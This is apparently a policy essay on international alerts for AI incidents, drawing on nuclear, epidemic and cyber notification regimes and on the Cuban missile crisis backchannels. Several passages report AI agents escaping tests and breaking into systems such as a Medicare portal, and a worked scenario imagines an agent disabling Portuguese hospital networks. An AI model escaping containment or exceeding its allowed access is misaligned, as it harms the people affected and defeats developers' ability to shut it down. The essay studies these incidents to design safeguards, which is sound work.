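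The UN can also give governments a common set of facts. Security Council Report points out that Council members have no single source of analysis on how new technologies affect peace and security. The panel could fill part of this gap. A minister who has read that AI agents can escape from tests may be slower to blame a hostile state when hospital computers fail. This benefit seems real but modest, and it depends on the panel's reports keeping up with the technology. The panel has warned that policymakers may get the evidence they need only when it is too late to act.

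Shared facts help less if important governments stay away. In June 2026, following a General Assembly resolution, UN members held their first exchange on military AI under UN auspices. Klare (2026) reports that the United States did not attend. Although American officials can read the papers, they would not have heard which military uses of AI worry other governments, or met the diplomats they might need to call.

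Guterres seems to accept that the UN's own meetings are not enough. In the November debate, he urged states to set up direct communication channels to prevent miscalculation and escalation, according to Javan Online's *دبیرکل سازمان ملل متحد درباره خطرات هوش مصنوعی بدون نظارت هشدار داد* (2026). Two governments can set up such a channel without the agreement of the other 191 UN member states.

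## Alerts agreed in advance: nuclear accidents, epidemics and cyberattacks

A direct channel does little good if neither government knows when to use it. For nuclear accidents and epidemics, governments have settled this in advance. They took months or years to agree, usually by consensus, but a single government or official can now raise the alarm without anyone else's permission. For cyberattacks, they have agreed only on a list of people to contact.

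### Nuclear accidents

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 am on Saturday 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On Monday morning a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station more than 1,000 km away. Staff first looked for a leak in their own plant. Later that day Swedish scientists used wind data to trace the radiation to the Soviet Union, but officials in Moscow told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. Soviet television announced the accident in a short statement at 9 pm, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

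The Soviet leaders were secretive but also badly informed. Most radiation meters at the Chernobyl plant could show no more than 3.6 roentgens an hour, and managers reported that maximum to Moscow as the actual level. Levels near the reactor were thousands of times higher.

On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident by consensus. It came into force a month later. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this speed partly to the IAEA, which gave governments a place to negotiate, and partly to a danger that nobody could ignore any longer. In 1985 the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on reporting such accidents, which also helped. This supports Wilkinson and colleagues' case for drafting agreements before a crisis, although the guidelines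 had not led Moscow to report the accident promptly in April.

The convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material may cross a border in amounts that matter for another country's safety. The government responsible must then notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and tell them what happened, when and where. It must follow up with whatever it knows about the cause, the weather and the likely course of the release. Each party must also name a contact point that is available at all times. The inbox that Australian staff checked once a day would not have met this requirement.

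The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to report. The word "forthwith" gives a government room to confirm the facts first, and the convention lets that government judge whether a release matters for other countries. The duty does not cover nuclear weapons, though the five states that officially had them at the time promised to report accidents with them voluntarily.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists' calculations pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its nuclear complex there was the source, and no government reported an accident. The amounts that reached other European countries were harmless, so a government could have argued that it had no duty to report. The stations detected the release without a report, as Forsmark had in 1986. The convention probably gets much of its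 strength from such instruments, because a government that expects its neighbours to detect a leak within days has little to gain by hiding it.

### Epidemics

The older international health rules required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China therefore had no duty to report SARS, a new and deadly lung disease, when it appeared in late 2002, and said little about it for months. In 2005 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted new International Health Regulations that cover any dangerous event, whatever its cause.

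Unlike an ordinary treaty, the regulations bind every WHO member state that does not reject them by a deadline. They now bind almost every state in the world.

A national health authority has 48 hours to assess an urgent event. Four diseases always require a report: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new type. For anything else, officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
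- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Without waiting for this notice, WHO can act on news reports or a doctor's message, ask the government to verify them, and expect a reply within 24 hours. If the government won't cooperate and the danger is great enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

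WHO's director-general can also declare a public health emergency of international concern, after hearing a committee of experts, even if the country where the emergency started objects. No official has a similar power for AI. Governments gave up their veto over such declarations in 2005, well before they knew which of them would want to use it. In return, they kept control of the response, since the recommendations that accompany a declaration are not binding.

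COVID-19 tested each of these steps.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A hospital in Wuhan reports unusual pneumonia cases to local health authorities |
| 31 December | Wuhan's health commission publishes a notice about 27 cases, and WHO staff find it online |
| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| 3 January | China replies |
| 5 January | WHO sends details to all member states |
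| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 22–23 January | The expert committee meets and is divided, and the director-general declares no emergency |
| 30 January | The director-general declares an emergency |

If the 72 hours began with the hospital's report, they ended on 30 December. WHO learned of the outbreak a day later, from a public website instead of an official notification, and China took about two days to answer a question that the regulations require it to answer in one. These delays were fairly short, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 30 days after the Wuhan notice. This was partly because the committee could not judge the danger well until China confirmed on 20 January that people were infecting each other. But an independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 concluded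 that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by the committee's first meeting on 22 January.

The declaration changed less than intended. The panel called February 2020 a month of lost opportunity, when many governments waited to see what would happen. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the pandemic as an example of what AI governance must avoid. They blame WHO's lack of enforcement powers, disputes over the origin of the virus and governments that put their own interests first. Their criticism applies mainly to the response rather than the alert, which reached every government by 5 January, when China had reported a few dozen cases.

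Countries that report promptly can also suffer for it. When South Africa announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. Under the regulations, governments should not restrict travel more than necessary, but the regulations can't stop them from doing so.

Governments amended the regulations in 2024. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, but the United States rejected them. They added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", but no level below the existing one. A lower level might have given the committee something to agree on when it was divided in January 2020.

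### Cyberattacks

The UN's cyber arrangement is much weaker. In July 2023 a working group open to all member states agreed by consensus to create a global directory of contact points, and the directory opened in May 2024. Each state may name a diplomat and a technical specialist whom other governments can reach about a cyber incident. More than 100 states had joined by mid-2025. The UN secretariat sends test messages from time to time to see who answers and has run an exercise with an invented incident.

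Joining the directory, sending messages and answering them are all voluntary. The directory sets no triggers or deadlines for messages. Messages between the contacts are confidential, so outsiders can hardly tell whether the directory has changed the course of a real incident. In its final report of July 2025, from which the United States partly dissociated itself, the working group handed the directory to a permanent UN mechanism that also decides by consensus.

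| | Nuclear accident | Epidemic | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | The state responsible for the facility | The state where the event occurs | Nobody |
| Trigger | A release that may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | One of four diseases, or two "yes" answers to four questions | None |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify | None |
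| Who receives the report | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | WHO | Whichever contact the sender chooses |
| If a state stays silent | Neighbours may detect the radiation | WHO can use other sources, ask questions and warn others | Nothing happens |

Consensus may explain some of the difference, but the subject matter explains more. No government wants a reactor to explode, but many governments carry out cyberattacks themselves. If they had to report attacks launched from their own territory, some would have to report their own spies. The same problem will arise with AI agents, because companies can lose control of them and intelligence services can deploy them on purpose.

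A list of contacts still has some value, as the WannaCry attack of May 2017 suggests. WannaCry was malicious software that locked computers and demanded a ransom. Within a day, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It disrupted over a third of the trusts that run National Health Service hospitals in England, forcing them to cancel appointments and operations. The attack cost the health service £92 million. Some trusts switched off their systems because central advice had not reached them in time.

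Private companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre led the first response together, mostly through people who already knew each other. Hospitals were lucky that the software had a simple off switch. A security researcher stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address that the software was trying to reach. American and British officials formally blamed North Korea in December, seven months later. Hospitals needed technical advice within hours but could wait to learn who was responsible, so a technical contact would have been more useful to them than a diplomatic one.

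### What past crises suggest for AI

Wilkinson and colleagues compared WannaCry and COVID-19 with the financial crisis of 2007–08 to find out when a crisis leads to lasting international rules. In their account, the response to the financial crisis worked because four conditions held at once. All the major economies suffered, institutions that could respond already existed, people understood how the crisis was spreading, and central banks and finance ministries had the authority to act. WannaCry led to reforms in Britain but few international ones, because no international body was responsible for dealing with it.

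Chernobyl supports the study's sound advice to prepare institutions beforehand, but it fits the condition of equal harm badly. Ukraine, Belarus and Russia suffered far more than anyone else, yet governments agreed on a convention in five months. Perhaps equal harm matters less for a duty to warn than for rules on banks, because warning a neighbour is much easier for a government than restructuring its financial industry.

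The study also suggests that international organisations need not wait for a treaty, because they can write their own emergency procedures and use them whenever a crisis affects their work. For example, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could draw up a procedure for AI incidents that cross borders. Such an office could collect and forward warnings fairly quickly, but it would have no right to demand an answer from a silent government unless member states gave it that right, as they did with WHO.

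### Deadlines for AI companies

For AI, legislators have so far focused on what companies must tell the authorities. The deadlines below come from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which compares Chinese and Western rules, and from *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, which makes the 2025 proposal.

| Rule or proposal | Deadline for the company | Status |
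|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours for safety incidents | Signed in December 2025 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches | Voluntary |
| 2025 proposal | Immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovery | Proposal to the United States |

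The 2025 proposal defines an incident in an unusual way. Before releasing a powerful model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model is not too dangerous to release. It might claim, for example, that the model cannot help an amateur find and exploit security flaws. Any event that weakens such a claim would count as an incident, even if nobody came to harm. The definition can therefore adapt to each model, but the company chooses the claims, so a vaguely written case would produce few incidents to report.

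The proposal borrows from American rules on nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. After an incident, the government agency could use access to the model to investigate the cause, and could order every relevant company to improve its safeguards. A report from one company could therefore lead to better protections at the others.

However, the proposal covers only models released to the public. The agents in both 2026 break-ins were still in training or testing, so OpenAI would not have had to report either one. The reporting deadline also runs from discovery, so even a rule that covered unreleased models would not have shortened the 55 days OpenAI took to notice the Medicare break-in.

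The EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should reassure companies that fear incriminating themselves, although the code doesn't promise them immunity.

None of these deadlines requires a government to alert another. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements even for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It found particularly clear gaps in cross-border information exchange and joint exercises. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential arrangements between allies.

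### When should an AI incident go abroad?

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) set out in full the eight criteria they tested on ten incidents. They started with 27 candidates and kept those that would affect the decision, had some precedent and could work with the information available at the time. They left out intent, for instance, because officials rarely know it at first and the health regulations apply to both natural and deliberate outbreaks.

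To see how the criteria work, suppose an agent escapes from a test at a company in Canada and starts to disable hospital networks in Portugal. Six hours later, nine hospitals have lost access to patient records and are turning ambulances away. Nobody is known to have died. The Portuguese authorities suspect a criminal gang, while the company's engineers have just noticed strange traffic from their test. An official who could see both sides' information would apply the criteria in order.

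1. **Was AI a cause?** The company's records show that it was, so the incident stays in the process. With the Portuguese evidence alone, the answer would be "we don't know". The paper treats such cases in two ways: one passage keeps them in the process while investigators continue, and another has investigators resolve the doubt before going on. Only the first would be fast enough here.
2. **Is the system in scope?** Yes. The paper excludes no field, not even military AI, though it expects defence officials to handle military incidents in practice.
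3. **Does the incident require immediate escalation?** Weapons assistance and stolen weights do not arise here, which leaves loss of control. The paper's test is whether the developer has a confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system. If the Canadian engineers cannot confirm that they can stop the agent, the process ends here with "escalate". Suppose that they can.
4. **Is it part of a pattern?** Officials look for earlier incidents with the same root cause. They go back about 30 days for a technical cause such as a shared model, 60 days for a similar way of using AI, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. They add up the harm from any incidents that match. Here they find none.
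5. **Is the harm serious enough?** Officials first check that the harm belongs to a recognised category, such as physical harm or damage to infrastructure. They then rate it on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and level 4 (severe) is enough to escalate. Nine hospitals without records could reasonably count as level 4, but a cautious official might choose level 3, "substantial", until a patient dies. Suppose this one does.
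6. **Does containing it require other countries?** Confirmed harm in two countries would be enough to escalate. So far only Portugal has suffered any, but the harm is still spreading across a border, and the people who can shut down the agent are in Canada. The answer is "escalate".

The last two criteria would matter only if the agent had already stopped. The seventh would escalate the incident if the damage were permanent and had consequences for other countries. The eighth covers near misses. If Portuguese technicians had disconnected the hospitals just in time, the outcome would be an "alert", provided the harm could have reached level 4 and the same failure could plausibly occur in other companies' systems or in other countries.

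For the seventh criterion, Gomez and colleagues measure permanent damage as *D*, the share of the change since before the incident that nobody can undo, on a scale from 0 to 1. Officials estimate it separately for four tasks: halting the harm, regaining control of the system, restoring the technology and restoring society. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 for the later tasks as well. Officials seldom know the true value on the first day, so they use the highest value consistent with the first reports. If the hospitals might have lost 30 percent of their records for good, officials would start with *D* = 0.3 for the technology and lower it when backups turned up. This reasoning comes from environmental economics, where Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can be better to avoid an irreversible step while still learning about its consequences.

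The criteria give a sensible result in this example because the warning goes abroad before anyone has died. SB 53 treats loss of control and the theft of weights as critical safety incidents only once harm follows. The paper adds that the law defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and that many incidents worth escalating would fall far short of those thresholds.

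But the example worked because one official could see everything. The Portuguese authorities alone could not have assessed the third criterion, since they did not know there was a developer, and they would have struggled with the sixth because they did not know where the agent was running. The company could have assessed both, but it knew nothing about the ambulances. The shorter version of the paper calls this "detection asymmetry" and argues that it justifies compulsory reporting, because developers see most of the early signs and have the least incentive to report them.

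The paper also leaves open who would receive an escalated incident. Governments settled this question by naming the IAEA for nuclear accidents and the WHO for epidemics. For cyberattacks, Canadian officials could look up a Portuguese technical contact in the UN directory, if both countries have named one.

### Are AI incidents too hard to detect and define?

A sceptic could accept that agreed alerts work for radiation and disease but doubt that they would work for AI. A radiation reading means the same in Sweden and in Ukraine, and a laboratory can identify a virus. But a break-in by an AI agent can look like one by an ordinary hacker, and much of the evidence is on one company's servers. Some incidents leave no trace even there. Gomez and colleagues cite a Russian disinformation campaign that triggered no warning in any AI developer's systems and was uncovered by intelligence agencies, journalists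 and media auditors.

The older fields were less tidy than the comparison suggests. The meters at Chernobyl gave misleading readings, and WHO's experts disagreed about COVID-19 for a week after they had the genome of the virus. The health regulations deal with uncertainty by basing notification on effects. According to the paper, a government need not confirm the cause of an outbreak before notifying WHO. A rule for AI could likewise cover any sudden failure of several hospitals' computers that might spread abroad. Officials could identify such a failure within hours and report later whether an AI system was responsible.

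Such a rule would produce false alarms, and a simple calculation shows how many are worth accepting. Let *p* be the probability that an incident is serious, *L* the harm that an early warning would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of a warning. A warning is worth sending when *pL* is greater than *C*, which means when:

*p* > *C* / *L*

If sending a warning would do 1 unit of harm and prevent 50 if the threat is real, a government should send it whenever the probability of a real threat is above 2 percent. But the government that sends the warning often bears most of the harm it does, as South Africa did, while other countries get most of the benefit. If only a tenth of the prevented harm would have fallen on its own people, the government counts a benefit of 5 rather than 50, and it will stay silent until the probability reaches 20 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why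 governments might agree in advance on a duty to warn. Each gives up some freedom to stay silent and gets earlier warnings from all the others.

The calculation treats each warning separately, but duty officers would learn to ignore warnings if too many were false alarms. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If every one of those notices went to a foreign government as an emergency, officials could easily miss the important ones. The "alert" level in the escalation criteria helps because it lets officials pass on information without waking anyone.

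*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* warns that governments may disagree about where a threshold lies or whether an incident has crossed it, and that this can block joint action. It adds that AI companies' own thresholds differ widely and that outsiders cannot reliably check them. Legal definitions can add to the difficulty. Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, which counts certain breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights as serious incidents, though an official could hardly establish such a breach at short notice. They recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand. A short list of events that always require a report would be easier to apply than a general definition. It would miss some incidents, as the old list of three diseases missed SARS, so governments would also need a broader test and regular reviews of both.

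The sceptic has a stronger argument about governments staying silent. Radiation crosses borders whether or not a government reports it, and sick travellers turn up in foreign hospitals. But the victim of a break-in by an AI agent may notice nothing, and Australia learned about the one at its Medicare portal only because OpenAI told it. A government that asked a company to keep such an incident quiet would have a fair chance of succeeding. An AI agreement would therefore need something like WHO's right to act on unofficial reports and demand an answer. A suspicious hospital technician or a worried employee at an AI company could then set off an inquiry even if their governments preferred to say nothing.

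## The Cuban missile crisis: a backchannel beside a public debate

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union had no agreed way to warn each other and no fast line between their leaders. They settled the Cuban missile crisis through letters, a debate in the UN Security Council, appeals from the UN secretary-general and a secret offer that President John F. Kennedy's brother delivered orally. Both governments have since released many of their records, so historians can compare a messenger's account of what he said with the other side's report of it.

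Kennedy learned on 16 October that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He deliberated in secret for six days with a group of advisers called ExComm. On 22 October he announced on television that, from 24 October, the US Navy would intercept ships bound for Cuba. He called this a "quarantine" because a blockade would legally have been an act of war.

### U Thant's appeals

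Almost half of the UN's members, mostly countries in neither bloc, asked the acting secretary-general, U Thant of Burma, to step in. On 24 October he sent identical messages to Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asking for a pause of two to three weeks in which the Soviet Union would stop shipping arms to Cuba and the United States would stop searching ships.

Diplomats on both sides disliked Thant's appeal. The American ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, asked him to delay it a day because it did not mention the missiles, but Thant refused. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, scolded Thant for not condemning the blockade. Khrushchev embarrassed Zorin by accepting the appeal the next afternoon.

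By that time Thant was already sending a second appeal, which the Americans had written. In *Unsung Mediator*, Dorn and Pauk (2009) reconstruct how this happened from a page they found in the UN archives. Late on 24 October Kennedy told George Ball, a senior State Department official, that he wanted to give the Soviets "enough of an out" to stop their ships without seeming to surrender. Stevenson got Thant out of bed that night and gave him a typed list of points at 10.30 the next morning. Thant's new messages followed the list almost word for word but presented it as his own proposal. He asked Khrushchev to keep his ships out of the interception area for a limited time and asked Kennedy to avoid confronting them. Khrushchev agreed on 26 October.

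Thant's appeals mattered more for the Soviet ships still heading for Cuba than for those that had already turned round, and they helped keep Kennedy patient. On the evening of 25 October, Kennedy told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that he did not want to sink a ship while Thant was arranging for the Russians to stay away. Stevenson later told American senators that Thant's intervention had diverted the Soviet ships, but that gives Thant too much credit. Kennedy knew on 24 October, before Khrushchev had answered any appeal, that many of the ships had turned round.

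Thant could help in this way only while Moscow believed he spoke for himself. Khrushchev may have used him similarly. In the Council on 24 October, Thant suggested that the Soviet Union might withdraw its weapons if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. This exchange became the core of the public settlement. He said he got the idea from a speech by Cuba's president. The historians Ernest May and Philip Zelikow think a Soviet official may have given it to him.

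### Stevenson and Zorin in the Security Council

The Council's most famous meeting on the crisis began at 4 p.m. on 25 October. Kennedy had telephoned Stevenson just beforehand and insisted on a moderate speech, because Washington was still waiting for Khrushchev's answer to Thant. When news came that the answer was favourable, Stevenson was free to attack. He demanded that Zorin say, yes or no, whether the Soviet Union was placing missiles in Cuba, and said he was ready to wait for the answer "until hell freezes over". Then he showed the Council aerial photographs of the missile sites. According to Time's *United Nations*, he offered to direct a UN team to the sites and said the Council's job was "not to score debating points".

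Zorin never answered the question, and Dorn and Pauk think he probably did not know about the missiles. He gave Moscow a cheerful account of the evening in his *Telegram from the Soviet representative to the United Nations, Valerian Zorin* (1962), writing that Stevenson had been on the defensive, that the Soviet side had ridiculed the photographs as fabrications, and that no other member had supported the American "propaganda". Two days later Khrushchev publicly offered to remove the missiles, so the Soviet side could no longer pretend they were not there.

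The Council received three draft resolutions, one American, one Soviet and one from neutral states, but voted on none of them. The Soviet Union could have vetoed the American draft, and Stevenson told the meeting that his government could not delay its measures while it waited for a veto. Egypt (then called the United Arab Republic) and Ghana proposed suspending the session so that the governments concerned could negotiate with Thant's help, and nobody objected. Zorin, who chaired the Council that month, noted that he could reconvene it at any time.

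The meeting therefore produced no decision, but it showed the American evidence to governments that had been asked to accept Washington's claims on trust. It also gave both sides a respectable reason to move from public argument to talks.

### Two letters from Khrushchev

On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long private letter that was vague about the missiles. He offered to declare that Soviet ships were carrying no arms to Cuba, and said that if the United States promised not to invade, Soviet military specialists would no longer be needed on the island. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate, encode and cable the letter in sections, and the last section reached Washington more than eleven hours after the embassy received the letter.

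The second letter, on 27 October, travelled much faster. JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis* explains that Khrushchev feared an invasion, so the Soviet leadership broadcast the text on the radio at 5 p.m. Moscow time without waiting for translation and telegraph. Khrushchev now also wanted the United States to remove the Jupiter nuclear missiles it had stationed in Turkey under a NATO decision.

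The broadcast saved hours, but the Turks also heard the proposal, and their government sharply rejected it. Kennedy thought the Jupiters had little military value, and he told his advisers that the proposal would look like "a very fair trade" to any rational man. But if he accepted it in public, NATO governments could conclude that the United States would give up an ally's weapons under threat.

ExComm spent much of the day arguing about which letter was the real offer. Some members suspected that Khrushchev's colleagues had overruled him. Zorin told Thant that the first letter was meant to reduce tension and the second contained the actual proposal. In the afternoon the advisers learned that a surface-to-air missile had shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over Cuba, killing the pilot. The military chiefs recommended a massive air strike on 28 or 29 October and preparations to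 invade.

### The meeting on 27 October

That evening Kennedy replied in writing to the letter of 26 October, accepting its terms without mentioning Turkey. He answered the second letter's demand about Turkey through his brother Robert, the attorney general, who met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone at the Justice Department at 7.45 p.m.

Both men wrote accounts of the conversation. Dobrynin's is *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). Kennedy addressed his, *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), to the secretary of state three days after the conversation.

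| Subject | Dobrynin's cable | Robert Kennedy's memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| The Jupiters | The president sees no insurmountable difficulty | "No quid pro quo" is possible, and NATO must decide |
| When they would go | In four to five months | "Four or five months", in a sentence that somebody crossed out by hand |
| Secrecy | The president can say nothing public, and only two or three others in Washington know | Not mentioned |
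| Deadline | An answer on Sunday, as "a request, and not an ultimatum" | A commitment by the next day, as "a statement of fact" |
| If the missiles stay | War could follow, with millions of dead | The United States will remove them, and both Americans and Russians may die |

Dobrynin's version of the offer is more believable. He had no reason to invent a concession that his government would then expect to receive, whereas Robert Kennedy had good reason to leave it out of an American file. When they met again on 30 October, Robert Kennedy confirmed an "understanding" on the bases in Turkey, as Dobrynin reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962).

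The condition of secrecy is less clear. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, was at the small meeting that approved the offer. In a memoir excerpted by the National Security Archive, he says that Robert Kennedy was to warn Dobrynin that any Soviet mention of the assurance would make it void. The cable of 27 October records that the matter was extremely confidential but contains no such warning. Perhaps Robert Kennedy put it more gently than his instructions required. He certainly understated how many people knew, because Bundy counted nine.

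Moscow tried to get the promise in writing. On 29 October Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy an unsigned letter from Khrushchev to the president. Kennedy wrote in the *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962) that he thought it misdescribed his conversation with Dobrynin. He kept the letter overnight and returned it the next day, saying that a confidential spoken exchange was better. The United States would remove the Jupiters but would not mention any connection with Cuba. It had dismantled those in Turkey by late April 1963.

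It's uncertain how much the secret offer contributed to ending the crisis. Khrushchev accepted the public terms on Moscow radio on Sunday 28 October. According to Dorn and Pauk, before he received Dobrynin's report he had told his colleagues that they must retreat. He was already alarmed by the downing of the U-2 and by a message from Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, that seemed to urge a nuclear first strike. The report reinforced his decision and probably made it easier to defend.

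Kennedy had also prepared a public way to make the same trade. On 27 October he had Secretary of State Dean Rusk give Andrew Cordier, a former UN official in New York, a statement proposing that both sides withdraw their missiles. If Khrushchev turned down the secret version, Rusk could signal Cordier to take the statement to Thant, who would issue it as a UN proposal. Nobody can know whether Kennedy would have ordered the signal, but he evidently thought he could publicly accept the trade if it came from the UN rather than Moscow.

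### What made the backchannel work

As attorney general, Robert Kennedy had no authority over missiles. But Dobrynin knew that Kennedy spoke for the president, which mattered more than any formal title. Kennedy was the president's brother, and he went straight back to the White House after he and Dobrynin talked.

When Robert Kennedy visited the Soviet embassy on 23 October, he told Dobrynin that he had come on his own and not on the president's instructions. In his report to his brother the next day, *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962), he wrote that he had made the points "as you suggested". Dobrynin could probably guess that the president was behind the visit. A deniable message is useful when the recipient is confident who sent it but outsiders can't prove it. Leaving the Jupiter offer out of the official letter and returning Khrushchev's letter both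 helped keep the offer deniable.

The backchannel also let the president convey what he could not put in his official letters. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin frankly that the obstacle in Turkey was political, because announcing a withdrawal would tear NATO apart. If the president had been willing to say everything in his letter, the meeting would have added little except urgency.

Robert Kennedy did add urgency by asking Dobrynin for a clear answer the next day, without long discussion, and giving him a direct telephone number at the White House. A deadline was necessary because the armed forces were still moving while the diplomats talked, but it could have sounded like an ultimatum, which Khrushchev would have found hard to obey. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, in an extract that the National Security Archive reprints, think Kennedy and Dobrynin agreed to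 call it a request. They also point out that Kennedy predicted a Soviet counterattack in Europe if the United States bombed Cuba. This was an odd thing to admit while making a threat, but it made sense if he wanted Khrushchev's help in avoiding a war that neither leader wanted.

### Does secrecy help an opponent to give way?

Fearon argues that leaders make their words believable by tying their hands in public, which suggests that private threats are less credible. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, argues that they can still be useful because the leader being threatened also has an audience at home. A public threat makes it humiliating for him to comply, but he can give in to a private one without anyone knowing that he was threatened.

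A calculation much simpler than Kurizaki's model shows how the two effects can balance. Let *c* be what the threatened leader loses by giving way, *h* the extra cost of being seen to do so, *w* his loss if he refuses and the threat is carried out, and *q* the probability he assigns to the threat being real. He gives way when

*q* > *c* / *w* if the threat is private, and
*q* > (*c* + *h*) / *w* if it is public.

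Suppose he rates the harm of war at 100, of giving way at 30, and of public humiliation at another 40. He will yield to a private threat if he thinks it is more than 30 percent likely to be real, but to a public one only if he thinks it is more than 70 percent likely. A private threat he believes at 50 percent therefore works as well as a public one he believes completely. These numbers are invented, and if the humiliation term *h* were close to zero, secrecy would have no advantage.

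Kurizaki's example is a dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada at the start of the twentieth century. Cuba fits his argument less neatly, because the side issuing the threat made the secret concession. Khrushchev had to withdraw his missiles publicly and could not tell the world what he had received in return. His government did not even tell Castro about the Jupiters. But he could tell his colleagues in the Soviet leadership, which mattered because they could remove him. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, later said that the president had this audience in mind. Khrushchev's colleagues still removed him in October 1964, with Cuba among their grievances.

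The usual objection to backchannels is that private messages are easy to bluff with and easy to disown, and the events of 1962 support it. Confidential conversations like those that helped to end the crisis had earlier helped to hide the missiles. About six weeks before the crisis, Dobrynin privately told Robert Kennedy that the Soviet Union had put no long-range missiles in Cuba and did not intend to. In mid-October, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the president that Soviet military aid to Cuba was purely defensive.

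The Soviets could more safely believe Kennedy's private promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey because they could check it. They would see within months whether the missiles had gone, and if Kennedy broke his word, Khrushchev could expose him. Kennedy had some protection too, because Khrushchev would have lost the withdrawal if he had disclosed the promise early. A private promise about something the Soviets couldn't observe, or one due years later, would not have had these safeguards.

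Some evidence also suggests that officials take private statements seriously. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) used machine learning to analyse more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–1963. It found that private Soviet statements affected the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public ones did, though actions affected it most. This weakens the claim that only public statements count, but it doesn't show that the private statements were true or that White House officials were right to trust them.

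### The offer that Moscow had not made

On Friday 26 October, Aleksandr Feklisov, who headed the KGB's Washington station under the name Fomin, had lunch with John Scali of ABC News. Scali then hurried to the State Department with what he described as Feklisov's proposal. The Soviet Union would dismantle its bases under UN supervision, Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons again, and the United States would promise not to invade.

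Rusk considered this the first concrete offer from Moscow. When Khrushchev's vague letter arrived that evening, ExComm read it together with the offer and concluded that they had an acceptable deal. Rusk sent Scali back to say, on the highest authority, that there were "real possibilities" in the offer. Feklisov asked repeatedly whether Scali really spoke for the White House.

Fursenko and Naftali found in *Using KGB Documents* that Feklisov had no such instructions. Feklisov reported in his cables that Scali, who was somewhat anxious about war, proposed the deal. Each man credited the other with the idea, and both may have been repeating what Thant had said in the Council two days earlier. Fursenko and Naftali doubt that anyone will ever settle who raised it first.

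Feklisov's report reached KGB headquarters at 2.20 p.m. Moscow time on 27 October, almost a day after Khrushchev sent the letter that it supposedly explained. Deciphering and summarising it took about an hour, and it then sat in the KGB chairman's office for another four hours. Khrushchev had sent his second letter before the foreign ministry received a copy of the report. The contact therefore influenced neither letter, but Kennedy was convinced that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev personally.

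The mistake did little damage because the supposed offer was close to one Khrushchev was willing to accept. If Feklisov had added a demand of his own, Kennedy might have rejected a Soviet condition that did not exist, or made a concession that nobody in Moscow had requested. Scali and Feklisov had met on and off for more than a year, but that did not give either of them authority to speak for his government. When Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin, by contrast, each man knew whom the other represented.

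A message could also change after it reached the right person. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that some hotheads among the generals were "itching for a fight". Khrushchev's memoirs, dictated years later, instead describe a fear that the American army might overthrow the president. Dobrynin's cable contains no warning of a coup, and Rusk thought Khrushchev had either misunderstood or deliberately misused the remark.

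### What people learned from the false story

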